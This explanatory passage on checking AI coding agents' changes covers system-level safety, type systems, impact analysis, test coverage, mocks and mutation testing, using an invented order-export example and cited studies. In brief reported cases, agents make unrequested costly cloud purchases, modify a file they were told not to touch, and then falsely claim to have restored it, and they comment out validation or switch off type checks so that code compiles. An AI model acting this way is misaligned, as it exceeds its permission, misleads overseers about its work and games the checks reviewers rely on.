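# Verifying that code changes written by AI agents are safe for the whole system, beyond compilation and tests

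## What does it mean for a code change to be safe for the whole system?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a program's files and their history), edits those files and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a task. Earlier tools suggested the next few lines and left the rest to the programmer. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of accidents with coding agents, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) regard the move from suggesting code to carrying out the work as the main source of the dangers they describe.

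Teams usually accept an agent's change once the code compiles, the tests pass and a reviewer approves it. Such a change can still send a customer two parcels, let one customer act as another, or flood a partner company's servers with requests at midnight. Whether it does depends on many things outside the files the agent edited.

### From the task to the running system

An agent starts with a task written in ordinary language, often taken from the team's list of open issues. It searches the repository, opens the files that seem relevant and edits them. It saves its edits in increments called commits, then submits them together as a pull request, a proposal that the team add them to the main copy of the code. A *change* is a set of edits proposed together in this way.

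The next step is compilation, which translates the source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. After that comes the test suite, a set of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong, and in most tests it is a value that somebody typed in. Test suites are largely used to catch *regressions*, behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Tests often replace an outside service with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, to avoid shipping real parcels or charging real cards. Agents run the compiler and tests themselves, often many times, and use the error messages to correct their edits.

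A reviewer then reads the difference between the old and new text and approves the change or asks for revisions. Merging adds the change to the main copy. Deployment installs the new version in production, the machines that serve users.

These gates can stop a change from reaching users, but they don't restrict what the agent does while it works. Al Hasan and Biswas retell a public bug report from a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up services on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a development dataset. Without warning, the agent created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and needless duplicates of other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. Each purchase was an *external write*, an action that changes state outside the process or the repository, such as a database update,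 file upload, payment or message. An external write takes effect as soon as the agent runs the command, before there is a pull request to review.

### An invented example: the order export

In a hypothetical example, a shop runs a nightly job that sends the day's orders to a warehouse company through the warehouse's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to call its own. Several copies of the job, called workers, run at the same time and split the orders between them. The warehouse has recently been slow to reply, and the job stops waiting on slow calls and leaves those orders unsent. A developer asks an agent to make the job handle slow replies.

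The agent's patch retries a call up to three times if it gets no reply in time. It also moves the sending code into a helper function that the nightly job now shares with a web endpoint, an address on the shop's site that accepts requests from browsers. A logged-in customer can use this endpoint to send an order to the warehouse immediately instead of waiting for the nightly job. The patch has three faults.

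- A retried order can end up in the warehouse's books twice. The warehouse may record an order and answer only after the job has stopped waiting. The job counts the silence as a failure and sends the order again, and the warehouse records another one. Retries would do no harm if the request were *idempotent*, that is, if carrying it out several times left the same state as carrying it out once. This request creates a new order each time.
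- The helper takes the customer account from the request instead of from the logged-in session. In the nightly job that is harmless, because the shop's own database supplies the account. At the web endpoint the request comes from a browser, and a customer who alters it can enter somebody else's account. Between the browser and the shop's server runs a *trust boundary*, a line across which data or requests pass between parts of a system that hold different authority or deserve different trust. The helper lets the account number across with no check.
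- All workers wait the same fixed time before they retry. When the warehouse slows down, many calls run out of time together, so the workers also come back together, and the burst lands on a service that was already struggling.

The patch compiles and passes its tests, because they run against a mock of the warehouse API that doesn't respond to the first call and accepts the second. The mock doesn't record orders, so it wouldn't show a duplicate. The test data contain only one customer, so the customer in the request always matches the one in the session, and the tests start only one worker.

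### Four claims about a change

A reviewer who approves this patch accepts four claims at once:

1. The change is well formed.
2. It does what the task asked.
3. It does nothing else that matters.
4. The system that contains it keeps its invariants.

An *invariant* is a statement that must stay true in every state the system can reach. The shop has at least two undisputed invariants: the warehouse holds each order at most once, and a customer can act only on their own account.

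A well-formed change may not do what the task asked. Suppose the agent had written a loop that retries when the warehouse sends an error message but not when no reply arrives. The code would compile, but the system would still lose orders when the warehouse replied slowly.

The agent's actual patch does what was requested, since orders no longer go missing when the warehouse is slow, but it also creates duplicate orders and gives strangers access to accounts. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a real case in which the developer had tried to rule out unrequested changes. The developer asked the agent to patch a live deployment on Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' code on its own servers, by adding new code without modifying any existing code or files. According to the developer, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported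 that it had restored the file.

"Nothing else that matters" is the hardest of these claims even to write down. A formal specification commonly states what must be true before a procedure runs and what will be true afterwards. For the export, the order must be paid before it runs, and the warehouse has the order afterwards. Neither condition covers the customer's other orders, the stock count or the queue of outgoing e-mail, and a list of everything that should stay the same would be longer than the rest of the specification. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, traced the length and clumsiness of such specifications to the lack of a way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". The one-line task that an agent receives is far less precise than any formal specification and leaves the reader to judge what else must stay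 the same. Deciding what matters also takes judgement, because every change alters something, if only a log entry or the timing by a few milliseconds, and somebody has to know who relies on it.

A careful reader would find nothing to object to in the code for the fixed wait, because a single worker that pauses and tries again does what the task asked, and the pause touches no data. The overload appears only when many workers run at once and the warehouse is slow. It therefore involves *system-level properties*, which depend on how components, data, configuration and outside services interact and can't be determined by examining one component.

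Preserving the system's invariants also doesn't guarantee that a change does what it was meant to do. For example, an empty patch preserves every existing invariant but does nothing that anyone asked for.

### Why safety belongs to the system

In *Safety as a System Property* (1995), software safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component is behaving as specified, because the components together produce a hazardous state. She calls safety an emergent property, one that arises when parts operate together and has no meaning for a part by itself. Her software example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Some of its software components killed people, though the same components had caused no dangerous effects in the Therac-20. In her view, it makes no sense to ask whether those components were safe without knowing which machine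 they would run.

The shop's helper fits this pattern closely. Reading the account from the input was sound practice in the nightly job, but the same line of code became a security hole at the web endpoint.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates the point with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which engineers had expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, because its programmers had been told that such signals would mean this. It shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. In engineering, a component fails only when it does not perform the function its requirements set, and the legs and the software both met their requirements, so nothing had failed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component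 failure accident, in which something breaks.

Reliability, on these definitions, is the probability that a thing meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is any event with an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The book counts losses of money and information, so a shop can have accidents. Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure is higher. The retries in the invented patch create a smaller conflict of the same kind. They make the export more reliable by getting more orders through, but they also cause some orders to go through twice.

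The lander's software needed a requirement to ignore leg signals until the craft was near the ground, but only someone who looked at the legs and the engine control together could have known to write it. With that requirement, an ordinary test could have caught the error, and the crash would have counted as an ordinary software failure. This is why checks on single components are worth having. Leveson's remedy starts with hazards of the whole system and derives constraints on its parts from them. For the shop, a suitable constraint would be that every order carries a unique key and that the warehouse ignores a key it has already seen. A programmer can test for that in an afternoon, but nothing in the helper's code suggests that the test is needed.

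The book also separates requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways to fulfil it. A chemical plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and one of its constraints is that it must not poison people nearby. A task for a coding agent is nearly always a requirement. Invariants are constraints, and the person who writes the task tends to take them for granted.

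### What AI agents alter

A human programmer could have written the order-export patch with the same faults. Using agents changes how many such patches are submitted and how much of the system each one affects, and it often means that no one who knows the running system wrote the code.

The best evidence on volume comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records of engineers' work at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or never. Adopting coding agents raised the lines of code that engineers added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These averages include engineers who never used an agent, so heavy users probably gained more. Anthropic reports a much larger increase in its filing for a stock-market listing: more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026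 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Anthropic sells the tool in question, and according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company does not define "contribution" in the filing and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its metrics.

A reasonable current estimate is that AI writes 51.9% of code, the average across more than 400 companies in the second quarter of 2026 (DX, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, 2026). DX, which measures developers' productivity for companies, asked developers how much of their code AI had generated without major human rewriting. These answers are rough, and DX interprets them as the share of work that people hand to AI rather than as a count of lines.

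The same companies' median pull request grew 64% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 44 lines to 72. DX attributes the growth to wordy AI code, though its figures show only that the two rose together. A longer change also doesn't necessarily affect more of the system. The order-export patch might be sixty lines long, but it is dangerous because it connects a nightly job to a public web page.

The effect of a missing author is harder to measure. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers should aim primarily to build a theory of how the program's execution solves the problem, and that the program text is secondary. As evidence, he described a compiler that one group had written and another was extending. The second group had the full program text and thorough documentation, and was highly motivated. Naur reports that in several major cases they still proposed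 patches that would have wrecked the design, and that the original group saw the problem at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure.

Like the newcomers, an agent has the code and whatever documents the repository holds, but there may be no original group to correct it. Naur worried about theories that vanish when people leave. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, adds that with generated code, nobody may have formed a theory at all. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team whose simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places by the eighth week of a course. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together.

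One course team is an anecdote, and the wider evidence is not much stronger. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources, and found practitioners describing a loss of understanding that builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. The review does not estimate how common this is. Storey and Tavantzis et al. both acknowledge that developers relied on libraries and copied snippets they only half understood long before language models, but they claim that the gap in understanding now grows faster.

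A developer can integrate AI-generated code, tests and documentation without fully understanding the system's invariants, or "which business rules must always hold", according to *Skills for the future software profession* (2026). Spiros Xanthos, who heads Resolve AI, told IT Brew for *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that most of the context an AI system needs is outside the codebase, in the live systems that serve customers and deal with databases and outside services. Experienced developers learn this context over years, he said. This was his judgement as a practitioner, and he gave no data to support it, but the invented shop illustrates his point. A developer who had once dealt with double deliveries would ask what the warehouse does with an order it has already received. The agent had only the shop's repository, and the answer was in the warehouse company's software.

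## What do compilers and static analysers prove about a change?

A compiler works from the same repository as the agent, so it can't establish what the warehouse does with a repeated order either. But it can settle some questions about the code in the repository that testing leaves open. Its type checker, which checks how code uses its data, rules out certain errors in every run, including runs that no test has performed.

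A *type* is a label for a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a customer account, and it determines which operations a program may apply to that value. A type checker confirms, without running the code, that every operation receives values of a suitable type. A type system is *sound* if no program that the checker accepts ever produces an error of the kinds the system excludes, on any input. The usual proof shows that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step without such an error, and that every step leaves the program well typed, so the guarantee covers runs of any length.

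The guarantee holds only if the type system is sound and the program uses no *escape hatch*, a construct that turns off the check.

### One line that Rust rejects and one that it accepts

The programming language Rust excludes a family of memory errors that have long caused security holes in programs written in C. Every value in Rust has one owner, which releases the value's memory when it goes out of use. Other code may borrow the value through a reference, and a part of the compiler called the borrow checker confirms that no reference outlasts its value. It rejects this fragment:

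```rust
let label: &str;
{
    let order = String::from("order 1001");
    label = &order;
}                      // Rust releases the order's memory here
println!("{label}");   // label would point to released memory
```

A test could easily miss this error in a language that allowed it, because released memory often still holds the old text for a while. The next line has a worse fault, and it compiles:

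```rust
send_order(&order, request.account_id);  // should be session.account_id
```

Both account numbers have the type `AccountId`, so the type checker accepts either one. Using the wrong one is the security hole from the shop's patch.

### What lies outside the guarantee

Much of what can go wrong in a running system is not a type error:

- A value can have the right type and the wrong meaning. An amount in cents and an amount in euros may both be plain numbers, and the checker compares only the types.
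- Programs often keep names in strings or configuration files. If an agent renames a function, the compiler flags every direct call that still uses the old name. A scheduler that looks up the job as `"nightly_export"` fails only when it tries to start it, because the compiler treats that name as ordinary text.
- With *reflection*, a running program finds a class or function by name and calls it. The name may come from a file or a user, so the target of the call may not be settled until the program runs.
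- Stored data outlive the code that wrote them. A new version may expect a field that last year's database rows lack, and the compiler doesn't read the database.
- Other programs call the system over a network, and their owners update them on their own schedule. The compiler checks the shop's new code against itself, not against the phone app that a customer installed last spring.
- Code marked `unsafe` in Rust may do things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address. As *KaPilot* (2026) explains, the keyword transfers responsibility for safety from the compiler to the programmer.

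Unsafe code in a dependency can also break a program that has none of its own. Many Rust packages, known as crates, wrap a C library in an interface that Rust treats as safe. The wrapper's developers have to express the library's rules as Rust types, and they can state a rule too weakly. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives a short program that uses `ssh2`, a crate for secure remote connections. The program requests the list of permitted login methods twice and then prints the first answer. The C library frees the first answer when the second request arrives, but the wrapper's types don't record this, so the program compiles and reads freed memory even though it forbids `unsafe` blocks in its own code.

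Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 16 widely used crates and confirmed 225 bugs that lead to undefined behaviour, which safe Rust is supposed to exclude. Maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 findings the researchers reported. A change written entirely in safe Rust can therefore still cause undefined behaviour through bugs in the crates it calls.

### Escape hatches in agents' code

An agent that has to make its code compile can correct the error or just stop the compiler from reporting it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which an agent cleared a type mismatch by commenting out the validation logic and leaving "TODO" notes in its place. *AdaTrans* (2026), which presents a tool for translating C into Rust, describes language models as frequently resorting to `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers when the borrow checker rejects their code.

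The best count of how often agents bypass type checks is for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Its `any` type switches off most checks on a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by humans. Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times. Agents also more often used assertions that tell the compiler to assume a value's type or that the value isn't missing.

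Requests vary widely around these averages, so the standardised effect is small (Cohen's *d* of 0.32). The agents and humans may also have worked on different kinds of task, and the data date from October 2025 or earlier. Not every `any` is a bug, either. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) examined 305 TypeScript projects and found that those using `any` more often had slightly more signs of poor code but not a larger share of bug-fixing commits. Still, each `any` removes a guarantee that a reviewer might assume the compiler had given.

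A compiler can help to prove that an edit hasn't changed a program's behaviour when the edit only adds type annotations. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add these annotations to old JavaScript projects. The compiler removes the annotations from the code that will run, so if its output is the same before and after an edit, the program's behaviour is unchanged. A script compares the two outputs after each edit and alerts the agent to any difference. Where an agent can't remove a type error without altering behaviour, it adds a comment that suppresses the error, and it marks real bugs for a human to examine.

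### Following a change to its callers

Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, so the compiled output will differ and somebody has to work out who depends on the old behaviour. *Change impact analysis* estimates which parts of a program a change may affect. It is a form of static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and in its simplest version it has three steps:

1. Build a graph with a node for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls.
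2. Mark the functions that the change edits.
3. Follow the arrows backwards from the marked functions to their callers, then to the callers' callers, until no new function turns up.

Suppose that a later patch alters the shop's helper, `send_order`. The helper used to return once the warehouse had confirmed the order. Now it places the order in a queue and returns immediately, and the order goes out afterwards. The relevant part of the program has six functions and five calls:

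| Caller | Function it calls | How the code names that function |
|---|---|---|
| `run_schedule` | `nightly_export` | directly |
| `nightly_export` | `send_order` | directly |
| `web_send` | `send_order` | directly |
| `send_order` | `post_to_warehouse` | directly |
| `replay_failed` | `send_order` | through a configuration file |

The analyser marks `send_order` and searches backwards from it. It reaches `nightly_export` and `web_send` in the first step and `run_schedule` in the second, where the search ends. The agent examines these three and changes `nightly_export` and `web_send` so that they wait for the warehouse's confirmation.

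The function `replay_failed` needed the same correction. It retries orders that failed earlier and deletes each one from its list as soon as `send_order` returns. But it reads the name of the function to call from a configuration file, so the graph has no arrow from `replay_failed` to `send_order`, and nobody examines `replay_failed`. After the patch, it deletes orders that the warehouse may never receive. The patch still compiles because `send_order` takes and returns the same types as before.

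The analyser misses `replay_failed`. A real problem that an analyser doesn't report is called a *false negative*. The analyser also lists `run_schedule`, which only starts the export at midnight and still works as it did before. Reporting a problem that doesn't exist is called a *false positive*.

Graphs produced by real tools often have missing arrows. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) tested three established Java analysers, WALA, OPAL and Soot. They ran a set of programs, recorded which functions called which, and compared the record with each analyser's graph, finding 1,459 calls that took place but had no arrow. That total combines the results of all three tools and covers only programs with at least one missing call, so it is not an error rate.

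In one of their examples, a program stores the name of a class in a variable and uses reflection to create an object of that class. OPAL can follow such a call only if the name is a constant in the call itself, so it leaves out the arrow. It gives no warning, so a user may conclude that nothing calls the function. Rafieian and colleagues built a system that adds the missing warnings to the analysers. In cross-validation, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs that weren't used to create the warnings.

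Static call graphs miss calls on other platforms too. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites a comparison in which 62 of 92 Android apps made calls that were missing from the static graph. For JavaScript, *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) notes that analysers can miss many calls in applications built on frameworks, which make up much of the web.

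### Why no analyser is always right

Better engineering can restore many missing arrows, but it can't produce an analyser that is right about every program. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program will ever call `send_order`. If we take any program that doesn't mention this function and add a call to it as the last line, the program will make that call if and only if everything before it finishes. The analyser could therefore tell, for any program, whether it finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, apart from those that hold for all programs or for none.

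An analyser can still be right about many programs, and its designers choose how it handles the rest. A sound type checker rejects some programs that would have run without trouble (false positives). A tool that searches for likely bugs usually also misses some real ones (false negatives), because its designers limit false alarms so that developers keep reading its reports. When such a tool finds nothing in an agent's patch, that means only that none of its rules matched.

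### Choosing among patches with impact analysis

An incomplete graph can still be useful. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave coding agents a map from source code to tests, so they could find and run the tests a change might break before submitting it. With small open models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, the regression rate fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling agents to write tests first, without giving them the map, raised the rate from the same baseline to 9.94%. The agents evidently benefited from knowing which tests to run, though the experiment covered only 100 tasks for one model and 25 for another.

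A more elaborate system, RAIM, uses impact analysis to choose between several versions of a change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition*, built it for adding features. RAIM draws a graph of the repository's files, classes and functions, asks a language model for five different designs, and turns each into a patch. It then examines every patch in three ways:

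- It locates the edited functions in the graph and counts how many places call them and how many functions they depend on.
- It follows the graph from the edited functions to the tests that depend on them, runs those tests on the old code, keeps the ones that pass, and runs them again with the patch. A test that now fails indicates a regression.
- It has the model write new tests for the requested feature and runs them too.

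The model scores each patch from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including safety for callers and for existing behaviour, and uses the reports to pick a winner.

This can prevent errors like one in a task on Pylint, a Python code checker that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The task was to add an option that controls whether classes from Python's standard library appear in the diagrams. An older system, Agentless, wrote a patch that removed those classes while Pylint was still reading the source files. This kept them out of the diagram but also destroyed the information about which of the user's own classes inherit from them. RAIM chose a patch that filters the classes later, when Pylint draws the diagram.

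RAIM's best configuration succeeded on 39.47% of 114 feature requests, compared with 28.95% for the best competing system, though the two used different language models. When Liu and colleagues removed the evaluation and let the model choose among the patches directly, the success rate with DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 34.21% to 22.81%. They removed the graph report and both sets of tests together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graph contributes by itself.

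With seven designs instead of five, the same model produced a correct patch for more tasks, but it picked the correct one less reliably and its overall success fell. Even in its best configuration, RAIM broke existing tests on 17.54% of the tasks. RAIM derives its graph from the source text, so an indirect call like the one in `replay_failed` could also cause it to miss tests it should run.

### When two analysers disagree

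Teams might need static analysis less if agents' patches got cleaner as models improved. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in two pairs of models: Claude Sonnet 4 and the later Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 and the later V3.2. All four tried to fix 300 bugs in Python projects, and the study kept only patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The later models each solved 133 tasks, while the earlier ones solved 108 and 79.

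Sun and colleagues compared quality only on the tasks that both models of a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They checked each patch with CodeQL, which searches the code for known bad patterns that affect security, reliability or maintenance, and CodeScene, which grades how easy the changed files are to maintain. Neither analyser showed a clear difference between earlier and later models.

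This result doesn't show that the models are equally good. The CodeQL counts differed in only five Claude pairs and four DeepSeek pairs. Even if all five had favoured the same Claude model, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also excluded the tasks that only the later models could solve.

The two analysers disagreed far more with each other. CodeQL reported that 5.3% to 14.8% of the patches, depending on the model, left the code with more problems than before, while CodeScene reported that 15.8% to 26.3% made the code worse. For the human developers' own fixes, CodeQL's figure was the higher one, at 50.5% compared with 19.6% for CodeScene. A team using only CodeQL would conclude that the models write much cleaner patches than people do, while a team using only CodeScene would find little difference.

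Much of the disagreement comes from what the tools measure. A patch can create a circular import between two files, which CodeQL reports, without making either file much harder to maintain. It can also make a function longer and more tangled without matching any CodeQL rule. When a patch moves code, CodeQL may list an old problem as removed in one place and new in another. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the figures as changes in what the tools report, not as direct evidence that the code got better or worse. Using both tools lets a team check for more patterns, but agreement between them wouldn't show that the warehouse gets each order only once.

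### Making types carry more

A team can have the compiler catch some additional errors by giving different types to values that look alike but are not interchangeable. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a web page to treat text as code, which then runs in another user's browser. The page's program usually stores both trusted and untrusted text as strings. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes how Google separated the two. Its compilers reject direct use of the browser functions that can run text as code, and the replacements accept only special types such as `SafeHtml`. Programmers can obtain a `SafeHtml` value from fixed text in the source code, a function that strips out dangerous parts, or a template that neutralises whatever it inserts. They can also force the conversion of any string, but a security expert must review each such conversion.

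The shop could introduce a type `VerifiedAccount` that only two functions can create, one that reads the logged-in session and one that loads an account from the shop's own database. If `send_order` accepted nothing else, an endpoint that passed on the account from the browser's request wouldn't compile. [Tracing untrusted data through code that lacks such types takes a separate technique, taint analysis.]

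In an existing codebase, the new type breaks every old caller at once. Google kept development going by automatically exempting old files, which its teams then cleaned up gradually or left until they replaced the code. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of its more than one million JavaScript files were exempt. One product with a few tens of web engineers needed about a year to clean up most of its old code. Outside researchers reported 10 vulnerabilities of this kind in that product the year before the clean-up, 2 during the clean-up year and 1 the year after. These are small numbers from one product with no comparison group, although new code across the company also seemed to fare better than old code.

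Google received an average of fewer than eight requests a week for new exemptions over the first months of the company-wide rollout. It could handle them because its security engineers took turns reviewing them and answering questions, and because its central repository rejects code that doesn't compile. A small firm would have to find that expertise among its ordinary developers.

Even then the guarantee has gaps. TypeScript's designers left its type system unsound to make old JavaScript easier to convert, and a programmer can deliberately forge a `SafeHtml` value. Wang and colleagues rely on such code looking strange enough for a reviewer to notice. An agent that meets a type error at `VerifiedAccount` might do the same to get its patch to compile, so the shop would have to send every forced conversion to a person who knows why the type exists.

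## What does a passing test suite show?

A type such as `VerifiedAccount` can keep a stranger's account number out of `send_order`, but finding out what happens when the warehouse replies late requires running the code. A test runs the code on inputs chosen by the test's writer, and an oracle compares the result with the expected one. A passing suite shows that every result the oracles checked was as expected for those inputs. Harm can still come from code that no test runs, results that no oracle checks, and outside services that behave differently from their mocks.

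### Every line runs and the order arrives twice

Written in Python, the helper from the order-export patch might look like this:

```python
def send_order(order, account_id):
    for attempt in range(4):          # one call and up to three retries
        try:
            return warehouse.create(order, account_id)
        except Timeout:
            pause(30)                 # seconds
```

The agent's test uses a mock that times out on the first call and accepts the second. Another stand-in, not shown in the listing, replaces `pause` so the test doesn't take half a minute.

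```python
def test_slow_reply():
    warehouse.create = Mock(side_effect=[Timeout(), "accepted"])
    assert send_order(order, account_id) == "accepted"
```

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Here the first call times out, the helper pauses, and the second call returns a result. Every line of the helper has run, so its line coverage is 100%.

The real warehouse also returns "accepted" when the retry has created a duplicate order. The test can't detect the duplicate because it checks only the return value and its mock keeps no record of orders.

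A programmer could replace the mock with a *fake*, a simplified component that does some real work. The fake would add each order to a list before timing out, and the test would check that the list contains the order only once. The agent's patch would fail this test. The fake takes perhaps ten lines, but whoever writes it must already know that the warehouse can record an order without confirming it.

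Full line coverage also doesn't mean the tests cover every path through the code. If the warehouse fails to respond four times, the loop ends and the helper returns nothing. No test covers this case, even though the tests run every line involved.

### How much of an agent's change do the tests run?

Real suites often run much less of an agent's change than this one does. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests from a public collection of work by five coding agents, most of it by OpenAI's Codex. Of the requests that changed program code, 50.4% changed no test file.

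To measure coverage, the researchers took merged requests from projects they could build. They ran each project's whole test suite and counted how many of the executable lines the agent had added were run. If the agent had changed tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again. The difference in coverage between the two runs is what the agent's own tests contributed.

| | Java | Python |
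|---|---|---|
| Merged requests with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Agents' lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Requests that included test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Average gain from the agent's tests | 15.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Share of those requests with any gain | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python requests, the existing tests ran none of the lines the agent had changed. For these requests, passing tests provide no evidence about the new code unless the agent's own tests ran it.

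A pull request that doesn't increase test coverage of the lines it changes isn't always a sign of neglect. In many of the Java requests, existing tests already ran all the changed lines. In Python, about three quarters of the requests without a coverage gain did add new tests, but these ran code other than the lines the agent had added.

The tests covered error handling least. They missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java's error-catching constructs and 81.0% in Python's, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. The retry in the order export is error-handling code, since it runs only when a call has failed.

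The Java projects that the researchers could build were smaller and less popular than the rest of their sample, so the Java figures may not hold for large systems. The Python projects were typical of the sample.

### Tests that never use the feature

Coverage doesn't show whether a test checks anything useful. In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an app for concertgoers that he builds mostly with Claude Code. The agent also wrote the app's tests, more than 150 of which operate the interface in a browser. When users announce that they are going to a show, the app should save their attendance and add a post to their friends' feed.

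The agent's code saved the attendance, but for some shows it passed an empty string to a database column that accepts only identifiers of a certain form. The database rejected the post, and the error-handling code suppressed the error. Users saw a confirmation and didn't know that their friends saw nothing. The test confirmed that the button was on the page but never opened the feed. Meiklejohn had read the change and thought it looked right. He noticed the fault days later because the feed was so quiet.

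Another button linked to the livestream of that night's concert. The button disappeared every evening because a time zone error made the code treat that night's show as the previous day's. The test checked for the button only during the day.

Meiklejohn explains that the agent finishes a feature and then writes a test for the code path it has just built, so the test covers what the agent made, such as a button, but not what a user wants to do with it. He now prefers to have an agent operate the running app and record a video, because a viewer can see whether the post appears. He warns that a video shows only that one feature works at that moment. For instance, when the agent fixed how comment forms handled clicks, users could no longer click on search results. This is one developer's experience with one app, and he doesn't say how many faults the same tests caught.

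Mocks can hide this kind of failure even from a test that follows the whole task. Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a test with a mock gives assurance only if the mock matches the real component, and it may stop matching as the real code changes. They analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in projects that had adopted coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The other commits also used a wider variety of stand-ins, including fakes. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by the names in the code and didn't judge whether each was a sensible choice, so the figures don't measure how much of the agents' mocking is harmful.

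### When the author of the code writes the tests

The agent in the shop assumed that if no reply came, the order had not gone through. It wrote the retry loop on this assumption and then the mock, which times out without recording anything. The test passes because both contain the same mistake. Human programmers who misread a task also tend to write tests that fit the misreading, which is one reason to have someone else write the tests.

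Language models also often infer what a program should do from what it does. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model asked to judge assertions recognised correct ones less often when the code contained a bug. In one case it rejected a correct assertion because the faulty method returned −2.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what this does to a test suite. They planted small faults in the new code of 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. A language model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version.

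Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Charoosaei and colleagues call these tests *fault-enforcing*, because they fail when someone corrects the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most test generators would have discarded even those, since they keep only tests that pass on the code they receive. The remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both. Planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make, so these rates show a risk but don't predict its size in any particular project.

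A test for the order export could enforce the fault by asserting that the helper sends the warehouse only the order and the account number. If a developer later added the unique key that prevents duplicates, this test would fail, and the developer would have to work out whether the key or the test was wrong.

One remedy is to derive the oracle from the requirement, without showing the code to whoever writes the oracle. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with five language models and ten real bugs in a Java library. The models were given a written requirement but no code, and their oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The experiment was small, and the researchers had written each requirement from the known fix, so it already described the behaviour the tests needed to check. The shop's task mentions slow replies but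 not duplicates, so a model given only that task would have to infer the need to check for duplicates.

### Measuring tests with deliberate faults

*Mutation testing* estimates how sensitive a test suite is to faults. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are *mutants*, and a suite detects a mutant if at least one test that passed on the original now fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them, and the measure leaves them out:

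mutation score = mutants detected ÷ mutants that can be detected

Here are five mutants of `send_order` and the result of the agent's test on each:

| Change to the helper | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| `range(4)` becomes `range(1)`, which removes the retries | Fails |
| `range(4)` becomes `range(3)`, which removes one retry | Passes |
| `account_id` becomes `None` | Passes, because the mock accepts any account |
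| `pause(30)` becomes `pause(0)` | Passes, because a stand-in replaces `pause` |
| `range(4)` becomes `range(1, 5)` | Passes |

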